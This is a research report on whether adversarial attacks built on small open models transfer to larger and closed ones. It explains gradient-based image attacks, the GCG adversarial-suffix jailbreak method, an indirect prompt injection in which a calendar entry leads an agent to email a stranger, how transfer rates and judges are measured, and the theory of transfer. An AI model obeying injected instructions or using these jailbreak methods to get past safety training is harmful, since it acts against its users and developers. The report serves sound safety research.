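# Do adversarial attacks built on small open models work on larger and closed ones?

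## What adversarial attacks are and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input designed to make the model behave in a way its developer did not intend. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a chat message that ends in a string of odd characters, or an email with an instruction hidden in it. Building one usually requires studying the model closely, which the companies that run the most capable AI systems do not let outsiders do. But an attack built on one model sometimes works unchanged on another, and researchers then say that it transfers. If attacks transfer often, an attacker can do the hard part of the work on a small model that anyone can download and use the result against a large commercial one.

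### Attacks on images, chat models and agents

Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, programs that label pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave what has become the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

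The change looks like noise, but it is not random. A classifier has a loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the model with parameters $\theta$ is from giving the correct label $y$ to the picture $x$. The gradient of that loss with respect to the picture shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would make the error worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel one small step $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

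$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the picture. The change to any one pixel has little effect, but all the changes push the output in the same direction. In a simple linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays the same. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The formula for $\eta$ contains $\theta$, the model's parameters, so an attacker needs them to use it.

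Attacks on chat models have a different goal. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. For example, a chat model will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb, but it may start to answer if a suitable string of text follows the request. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as elaborate invented scenarios. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a search program finds and the attacker adds to the end of the request. The suffix often reads as gibberish and is easy to notice, but the attacker is the user and has no one to hide it from.

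In an indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions come from someone other than the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can plant instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are language models that read files and mail and act through software tools. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, give an example in which a user asks an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, who else is coming to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar and finds the event's entry, which contains an instruction to email a stranger amid a jumble of characters. The agent sends the email. The attacker needed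 only a way to write to the calendar. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that slips database commands into a field meant for data.

### Surrogate and target

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Hofer and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean having the model's weights (its parameters), architecture and gradients, and "black-box access" to mean only being able to send inputs and read outputs. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and calls everything between that and black-box "gray-box". By NIST's definition, most people who download a model are gray-box attackers, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data. This report uses the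 looser definition, in which a white-box attacker has the weights.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as the Qwen3 models. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is available only through its owner's service. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model they can inspect, such as an open-weight one, and tries it unchanged on a target model, such as a closed one. In early work on images, attackers often trained the surrogate themselves, sometimes on the target's answers to their queries. With language models, it is easier to download a surrogate.

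Some attacks on closed models use no surrogate. The attacker queries the target repeatedly and adjusts the input based on its replies. Hofer and colleagues tested such a method, in which one language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. Every attempt passes through the owner's servers, whereas an attacker with a surrogate works on their own machine and the target's owner sees nothing until the finished attack arrives.

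This is also why hiding a model's internals protects it less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the pictures that fooled the classifier before still fool it. The attacker can train a second classifier that has a usable gradient, build adversarial pictures on it, and use them on the original. According to OpenAI, this works very often.

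Transfer can be partial or stronger in one direction than the other, and a transferred attack sometimes works as well as one built directly on the target. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues compared two networks of the same kind that read handwritten digits, one trained normally and one also trained on adversarial examples. Attacks built on the normal network made it misread 89.4% of images, while attacks transferred from the adversarially trained network made it misread 40.9%. The adversarially trained network misread 19.6% of images under attacks transferred from the normal network, slightly more than the 17.9% under attacks built directly on it.

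### Finding a suffix with gradients

An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, but can't do the same to text because there is nothing between one token and another. Earlier automatic attacks had little success against chat models with safety training. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got around this difficulty in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

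GCG needs a number to minimise. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zou and colleagues chose a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply that way:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

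Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens, including the request and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the agreeable opening, which is $H$ tokens long. The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. An opening is enough because a model that has begun to agree tends to go on to fulfill the request. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, since each request has many possible answers and each answer fits only that request. A single agreeable word would be too short, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "sure" more likely.

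The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time. With 20 tokens in the suffix and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, which is far too many to try. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss, and shortlists the most promising tokens for each position. These estimates are crude because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. So GCG draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each candidate to compute the true loss, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats.

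Zou and colleagues wanted a universal attack, one suffix that works on many requests. They searched for a suffix that lowered the total loss across 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 requests not used in the search. When they attacked one model at a time, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers, complied with 98% of the new requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, complied with 84%. AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in the suffix before searching for a replacement token, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

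The same trick extends to models. If $p$ is the suffix, $x^{(j)}$ a request and $m$ a model, the search looks for

$$\min_{p} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_m\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

where $\|$ means placing the suffix after the request. The surrogate is then an ensemble of several models. A suffix that has only ever had to work on one model may exploit some quirk of that model. If it has to work on several at once, it is more likely to exploit something that they have in common, and with luck the target has it too. The gradients line up neatly only when the models divide text into the same tokens, which is one reason to choose close relatives. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna in two sizes, and in one run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Even this ensemble of four did not remove the problem of quirks. Success on models outside the ensemble rose during the first half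 of the search and then slipped back while the loss levelled off.

Both parts of the search loop depend on the weights. Computing the gradient requires working backwards through the model's parameters, and the exact check needs the probability of one particular opening, which a service that returns only text does not supply. The gradient may be the less important part. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to prompt injection and measured its attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal) on Qwen3-4B. The ASR was about 33% with random swaps, compared with about 25% with gradients. This may not hold for jailbreaks, and the random version still had to compute the loss of each candidate.

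The finished suffix is ordinary text, so anyone can paste it into a chat window, and the target model will process it like any other message, even if it divides the text into different tokens. Attacks can also work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Zou and colleagues found these attacks very easy to build, but the resulting embeddings typically match no actual text, and public services do not normally accept raw embeddings. They could, however, test their text suffixes on the commercial chat models of the time, where success rates ranged from about 2% on Claude 2 to over 80% on GPT-3.5.

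### Which differences decide the outcome

Several differences between surrogate and target could explain a spread that wide. The two models may differ in size, meaning the number of parameters. They may belong to different families, a family being the models from one developer that share a training recipe and usually data. Their training data may overlap a lot or hardly at all, and their safety training may be light or heavy. In the case people worry about most, a small open model against a closed frontier system, all of these differ at once, so if the attack fails, the failure alone doesn't show which difference stopped it.

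Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks had a high success rate on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. This is a loose case of distillation, the training of one model to imitate the outputs of another, and researchers on image attacks already knew that attacks transfer easily between a model and its distilled copy. If they are right, the low success rate on Claude 2 is weak evidence of better safety training. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by distilling open models from Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the attacks then worked better on those targets.

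Hofer and colleagues compared the effects of model size and model family on transfer. They tried GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models, all from 2025. On three larger Qwen3 models, two of them with 235 billion parameters, the injections succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call the gap "family-specific rather than purely scale-dependent", and in these results a nearly sixtyfold difference in size hindered the attack much less than a change of developer. However, they used only one surrogate, and an ensemble might have done better. Qwen models also share data, training recipe and safety training, so the study can't show which of these explains the transfer. Studies with other designs have reached other conclusions, partly because they score success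 differently.

If attacks transfer easily from small open models, a company that sells access to a closed model gains little protection from keeping its weights secret, and a rival's new open model may immediately give attackers a better surrogate. If attacks transfer only within a model family, secrecy gives considerable protection, unless the company has published a smaller relative of its product. Zou and colleagues took the first possibility seriously enough to send their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

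Whether attacks transfer also matters to the debate over open weights. NIST notes that the way a developer releases a model shapes what attackers can do. Someone who holds the weights can search for suffixes and can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses. That harm concerns the released model itself. Transfer would also harm third parties, because one developer's release could make another developer's closed product easier to attack. But defenders need white-box access too, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case attackers. The harm to third parties may also change over time. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap they measured will last as open models approach the capabilities of frontier closed models.

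## How transfer is measured, and why studies disagree

Researchers calculate transfer rates differently. Some count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, while others require the reply to contain useful harmful information. Some divide the number of successes by all the attacks they built, while others divide only by those that worked on the surrogate. Two teams can therefore run similar tests and report very different numbers.

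### Five measures, one set of results

In an invented example, a tester uses a surrogate to build one attack for each of 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the attacks succeed on the surrogate. The target gives harmful answers to 10 of the requests with no attack and to 24 with the attacks. For 22 of those 24 requests, the attack also succeeded on the surrogate.

Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th of $n$ requests and $\tilde{x}_i$ the same request with the attack added. $S$ is the surrogate, $T$ is the target, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if a response counts as a success and 0 if not. The plain attack success rate on the target is

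$$\mathrm{ASR}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(T(\tilde{x}_i))$$

which is 24% here. That figure credits the attack with requests that the target would have answered anyway. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, therefore subtract the rate without the attack:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\Big(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_T - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(T(x_i))\Big)$$

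The example now gives 14 percentage points. Negative differences become zero, so a suffix that makes the target refuse more often scores the same as one that does nothing. When the true effect is close to zero, this raises averages slightly because chance losses no longer offset chance gains.

Other researchers look only at attacks that worked on the surrogate. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, define transfer for image classifiers this way: an altered picture transfers if fooling the surrogate implies fooling the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, use the same definition for jailbreaks. As a rate, it is

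$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{\sum_i J(S(\tilde{x}_i))\, J(T(\tilde{x}_i))}{\sum_i J(S(\tilde{x}_i))}$$

or 22 out of 60, about 37%. This is close to what a careful attacker would experience, because they can test attacks at home and send only the ones that work there. It still includes requests that needed no attack. If all 10 of those are among the 22, the attacks gained 12 new answers in 60 tries, which is 20%. Hofer and colleagues' transfer rates are of this conditional kind, since they reused only injections that had worked on the surrogate.

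An attacker may also get more than one try. If a request counts as a success when any of $K$ responses passes the judge, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \le K} J(T(\tilde{x}_i)_k)$$

where $T(\tilde{x}_i)_k$ is the $k$-th response. For independent tries that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance over 90 tries. In the invented example, five tries would raise 24% to about 75% if every request had the same 24% chance. If 24 requests always succeed and 76 never do, five tries change nothing. A single-try rate can't distinguish the two cases.

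The tries can also be different versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of two attack families on three target models, found that the share of requests that at least one version broke was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single version's success rate.

Angell and colleagues ask whether results on the surrogate predict results on the target. They sample ten responses to each attack and score each response from 0 to 1. The mean score on the surrogate is the attack's strength, $\mu_S$. The attack succeeds on the target if the best of the ten responses there scores at least 0.5. They then compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning:

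$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(\mu_S(\tilde{x}_i) > \mu_S(\tilde{x}_j) \;\big|\; \tilde{x}_i \text{ succeeds on } T,\ \tilde{x}_j \text{ fails on } T\big)$$

with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts nothing, and 1 means that it sorts the attacks perfectly. In the invented example the only strength score is whether the attack worked on the surrogate. That was true of 22 of the 24 successes on the target and 38 of the 76 failures, so the AUROC is 0.71. Since AUROC depends only on the ordering, it can be high when almost nothing transfers: if one attack in 100 works on the target and it happens to be the strongest, the AUROC is 1. Angell and colleagues also average the two directions for each pair of models, which hides cases where attacks transfer mostly one way.

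Katzir and Elovici object to relying on average transfer rates. Their example is a traveller who wants to get past an airport's face recognition system and can test a disguise only on a surrogate model. An 80% transfer rate is no use to a traveller who would be caught the other 20% of the time. The objection is a good one when a failed attempt has serious consequences, but it has less force for jailbreaks, because someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot can usually try again.

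### Who decides that an attack worked

Every formula above depends on the judge $J$, and the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of formula. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Any response that contains none of them counts as a success, and Zou and colleagues scored their suffixes this way. Another kind of judge is a safety classifier, a model trained to label responses as harmful or harmless. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, which Meta built from a small Llama 2 model.

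A graded rubric asks how much help the attacker got. In StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

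A refusal scores 0, and so does a page of cheerful nonsense.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
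| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with a judging prompt | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with a judging prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Checking responses for refusal phrases tends to overcount successful attacks, while the original Llama Guard tends to undercount them. Two studies that use different methods will therefore tend to disagree even if their attacks worked equally well. The exact error rates depend on the mix of examples, and 100 of the 300 were harmless ones that Chao and colleagues added to test whether the judges would wrongly flag them as harmful.

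Souly and colleagues paid people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.484, and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012. The correlation between phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks and the human ranking was −0.39, so phrase matching tended to put the less useful jailbreaks on top. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training often also make it less capable. When they tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim of 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

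Success rates still depend on how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 requests. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% under a rubric that follows StrongREJECT. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first measure and last by the second. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. But they did not check their version of the rubric against human labels, and stricter judges do not always agree with each other. A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% and an attack based on nested fictional scenes at zero, while the rubric scored the fictional-scene attack at 37.3%. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared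 a refusal-phrase rule with three large language models as judges and found agreement only slightly better than chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.071 and 0.126, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Loose judges inflate transfer more than they inflate direct attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why with a formula. If an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate a study should expect to measure is

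$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Put in the refusal-phrase error rates from the table. An attack that truly works 30% of the time comes out at about 72%, and one that truly works 2% of the time comes out at about 65%. The judge has multiplied the first rate by 2.4 and the second by 32. Attacks usually work less well on a new model than on the one they were built for, so false positives make up a larger share of a transfer rate.

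By the same formula, judge errors can distort comparisons between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two models with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case from an earlier study, in which both judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful answer but rarely made this error on other models.

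### The requests, the samples and the filter

Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular set from Zou and colleagues. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on the others, so a single weakness can be counted as many successes. To avoid this, Meade and colleagues used a curated set of 25 requests. They built and tested their suffixes on the same 25, which favours the attack, so the test set is unlikely to explain the failed transfer in their results.

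Some other sets include requests that aren't harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models "succeeded" on 31% to 52% of the set without any attack. Plain attack success rate (ASR) counts all of these successes as transfer. Subtracting the baseline removes them, but the attack can then show a gain only on the remaining requests.

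The choice of test items matters for pictures too. Katzir and Elovici made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried them on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting values. The chance of transfer had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same image, but 0.18 over the whole collection, so a different choice of images could give quite a different transfer rate for the same models. Researchers must also choose whether to count any wrong label from the target as transfer, or only the same wrong label the surrogate gave.

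Success rates also depend on how many responses are collected for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got one. To test the effect of repetition alone, they sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with a slightly different judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 at an ordinary setting, with 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by refusal phrases, compared with 50% when judged by the rubric and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

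A fair baseline needs as many tries as the attack. Few transfer studies give it that many, and the number of tries they allow varies. Meade and colleagues take one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token. Angell and colleagues take ten and keep the best, so an attack that works once in ten tries counts as a success in their study but would probably count as a failure in Meade and colleagues' study. Studies also differ in how they combine results from repeated searches. Meade and colleagues normally average the results of three suffixes, but when they replicated part of Zou and colleagues' result, they reported the best of the three, which is the one a determined attacker would use.

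Counting only the attacks that succeed on the surrogate raises the measured transfer rate further. Angell and colleagues found that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate are more likely to transfer. A tester who keeps only the attacks that work on the surrogate ten times out of ten will therefore report more transfer than one who keeps every attack that worked at least once, even if both start with the same attacks and use the same models.

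### Targets that change

An open-weight model stays fixed after release, but the owner of a closed model can change it at any time without telling anyone. Chao and colleagues list this among the reasons many jailbreak results are hard to reproduce. Meade and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but left them out of their main analysis, partly because OpenAI may have patched the models against adversarial suffixes without their knowledge. The researchers also don't know which filters and hidden instructions surround the models, so when an attack fails, the model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped the request before the model answered.

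Patching matters especially for the best-known attacks. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, so anyone who tries their original suffixes now is also testing the companies' response to the paper. Blocking a known string can reduce its success rate to zero while leaving the model just as vulnerable to a new string found by the same search. More generally, Chao and colleagues note that transfer from an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one.

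Studies that name the same model may have tested different versions of it. "GPT-4" covers dated versions such as GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613, and Angell and colleagues note that each can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting that should remove randomness. The judge may also be a closed model, which its provider can change between two studies. A success rate for a closed target therefore applies to one version, behind one set of filters, on one date. Chao and colleagues keep a public archive of prompts and responses, so later researchers can score old responses with a better judge, but they can't get new responses from a model that its owner has withdrawn.

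### Four generations of Gemma

Old open-weight models remain available, so researchers can test successive versions side by side. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) does this with four generations of Google's Gemma models, from Gemma 1 with 7 billion parameters to Gemma 4 with 31 billion.

The attacks came from an evolutionary search that starts from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and varies the persuasion strategy and text encoding. For each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, it keeps the highest-scoring attack. The search needs only the model's responses, not its gradients. Mitra ran it three times on each model, then replayed each resulting collection of attacks on the other three models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model served as judge throughout, and an attack succeeded only if the target model did not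 refuse and its response was harmful.

| Model | Parameters | Release | Harmful answers, unmodified requests | Harmful answers, evolved attacks | Non-refusals, evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7B | 2024 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 2024 | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 2025 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 2026 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Safety did not improve steadily from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the three in every run and also did worst on unmodified requests. Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate, but its misinformation rate was 52.8%, compared with 16.7% for Gemma 2. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also takes images, and Mitra has no access to the training details that could confirm the explanation.

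Few of the attacks transferred. They produced harmful answers 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on generations other than the one they evolved against, with the lowest rates on Gemma 4. The unmodified requests did about as well or better. On Gemma 3, transferred attacks succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for unmodified requests. On Gemma 4, transferred attacks succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.6%. By Meade and colleagues' measure, transfer to both models would be zero. The comparison is rough because the evolved collections contain a different mix of requests and Mitra ran the unmodified ones only once per model.

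The rates look low partly because each collection includes attacks that failed on the model they were built on. About a third of the Gemma 3 attacks worked on Gemma 3, and 2.4% of the whole collection worked on Gemma 4. Even if all of that 2.4% had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 would have transferred, well below the 22% to 36% that Hofer and colleagues measured between sizes of Qwen3. They tested prompt injections within a single generation, while Mitra tested jailbreaks across several, so both results could be right.

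One study's main result changed when it changed its definition of a successful attack. The first version of *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. It reported 44% to 46% transfer to Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% to Gemma 4, and took the difference as evidence that Gemma 4's improvements held up against attacks in general. The November 2026 revision calculates that this method overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, compared with 2 to 3 for attacks tested on the model they were built on. Since harmful transfer was low between all generations, the low rate for Gemma 4 is weaker evidence of its improvements than the first version claimed.

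Even the corrected numbers call for some caution. Only 34 of 46 "harmful" verdicts from the smaller judge matched those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The revision withdraws the first version's claims of statistical significance, which came from a software error. With three runs per model, no difference between two generations could have reached the usual threshold for significance. Each generation is also larger than the last, and Mitra tested only one size of each, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a new training recipe.

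## What theory says about why attacks transfer

Mitra's Gemma comparison could not separate the effect of model size from that of training recipe, but a theory of why attacks transfer can make a separate prediction for each. The older theories come from work on classifiers that read digits, recognise objects or flag malware, because researchers can train dozens of these and change one thing at a time. Some of the theories' assumptions suit a digit classifier but not a chat model that has learned to refuse requests.

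### Gradients that point the same way

An attacker who has only the surrogate will change the input in the direction that most harms the surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much harm the same change does to the target. Let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's loss on an input, $\ell$ the target's loss on the same input, and $\epsilon$ the greatest length of change the attacker may make. A short step raises the surrogate's loss fastest along the surrogate's own gradient, so the attacker chooses

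$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|}$$

The target's loss then rises by roughly the overlap between this step and the target's gradient:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \hat\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\cos\theta \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the damage an attacker with the target's weights could do with a step of the same length, so the cosine is the share of that damage that transfers. If the cosine is 0.3, 30% of the damage transfers, and if the gradients are perpendicular, none does.

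Transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which the choice of surrogate doesn't affect. Suppose the target gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by $\gamma$. The transferred attack then succeeds when $\cos\theta \ge \gamma / (\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|)$. The steeper the target's loss, the lower this threshold, and the less closely the surrogate has to match the target.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s and malicious Android apps from legitimate ones. They trained surrogates and targets on separate samples of data, using models that ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks. When the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients was higher, a transferred attack tended to keep more of a direct attack's effect. On the digits, attacks built on surrogates trained with only a fifth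 of the data transferred about as well as those built on surrogates trained with all of it.

Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better than those built on complex ones. A complex model has a jagged loss surface, and the search for an attack may stop at a peak that exists only because of the particular examples the model was trained on. The same type of model trained on other examples would have its peaks elsewhere, so the attack may fail on it. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss surface with fewer of these peaks.

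The formula treats the loss as linear over the whole step, which is only approximately true. Demontis and colleagues also studied data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data. Some poisoning attacks built on a surrogate did more damage than attacks built on the target itself, a result the inequality rules out. They attribute this to the search getting stuck on the target, while a smoother surrogate can let it find better solutions.

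### Boundaries that lie close together

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in input space where its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many perpendicular directions lead across it. Suppose any step fools the model if its cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can meet this condition, or 44 when $\alpha = 0.15$. The inputs that fool a model can thus fill a region with many dimensions, and two models' regions are more likely to overlap the more dimensions they have.

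Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions for pairs of networks that read handwritten digits, changing each image by a distance of at most 5. For two fully connected networks, using the shallower one as the surrogate, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random changes drawn from the region between these directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images. An average of 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate and 2.24 of them transferred, although random changes from the region still fooled the target 63% of the time. The figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore describes only the fully connected pair.

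They also directly measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. From each image, they moved in a straight line until one model changed its answer, then continued until the other did. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. An attacker who moves an image a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore probably cross the target's as well.

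Judged by the distance between decision boundaries, defences that protect a model against direct attack may do little against transferred attacks. An ordinary neural network's boundary lay on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and a second ordinary network's boundary lay within 0.32 of the first. The gap widened to 0.63 when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples. An attacker would then need a change of about 2.27 to cross both boundaries, less than half the 5 allowed. But an average gap is a rough guide, and adversarial training gave considerable protection against transferred attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment.

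Some attacks transfer even though they are built without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each test image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. People could still read the digits easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Since the attack used only the data, something in the data must make these models vulnerable in the same direction.

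### Fragile patterns in shared data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an account of what that something is. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image is. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from the permitted set $\Delta$:

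$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature is fragile if it helps to classify ordinary images but a small change can make it point to the wrong label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will rely on fragile features as readily as on ears and tails. Two classifiers that learn from similar images will find many of the same fragile features, and an attack that flips these shared features in one classifier will flip them in the other.

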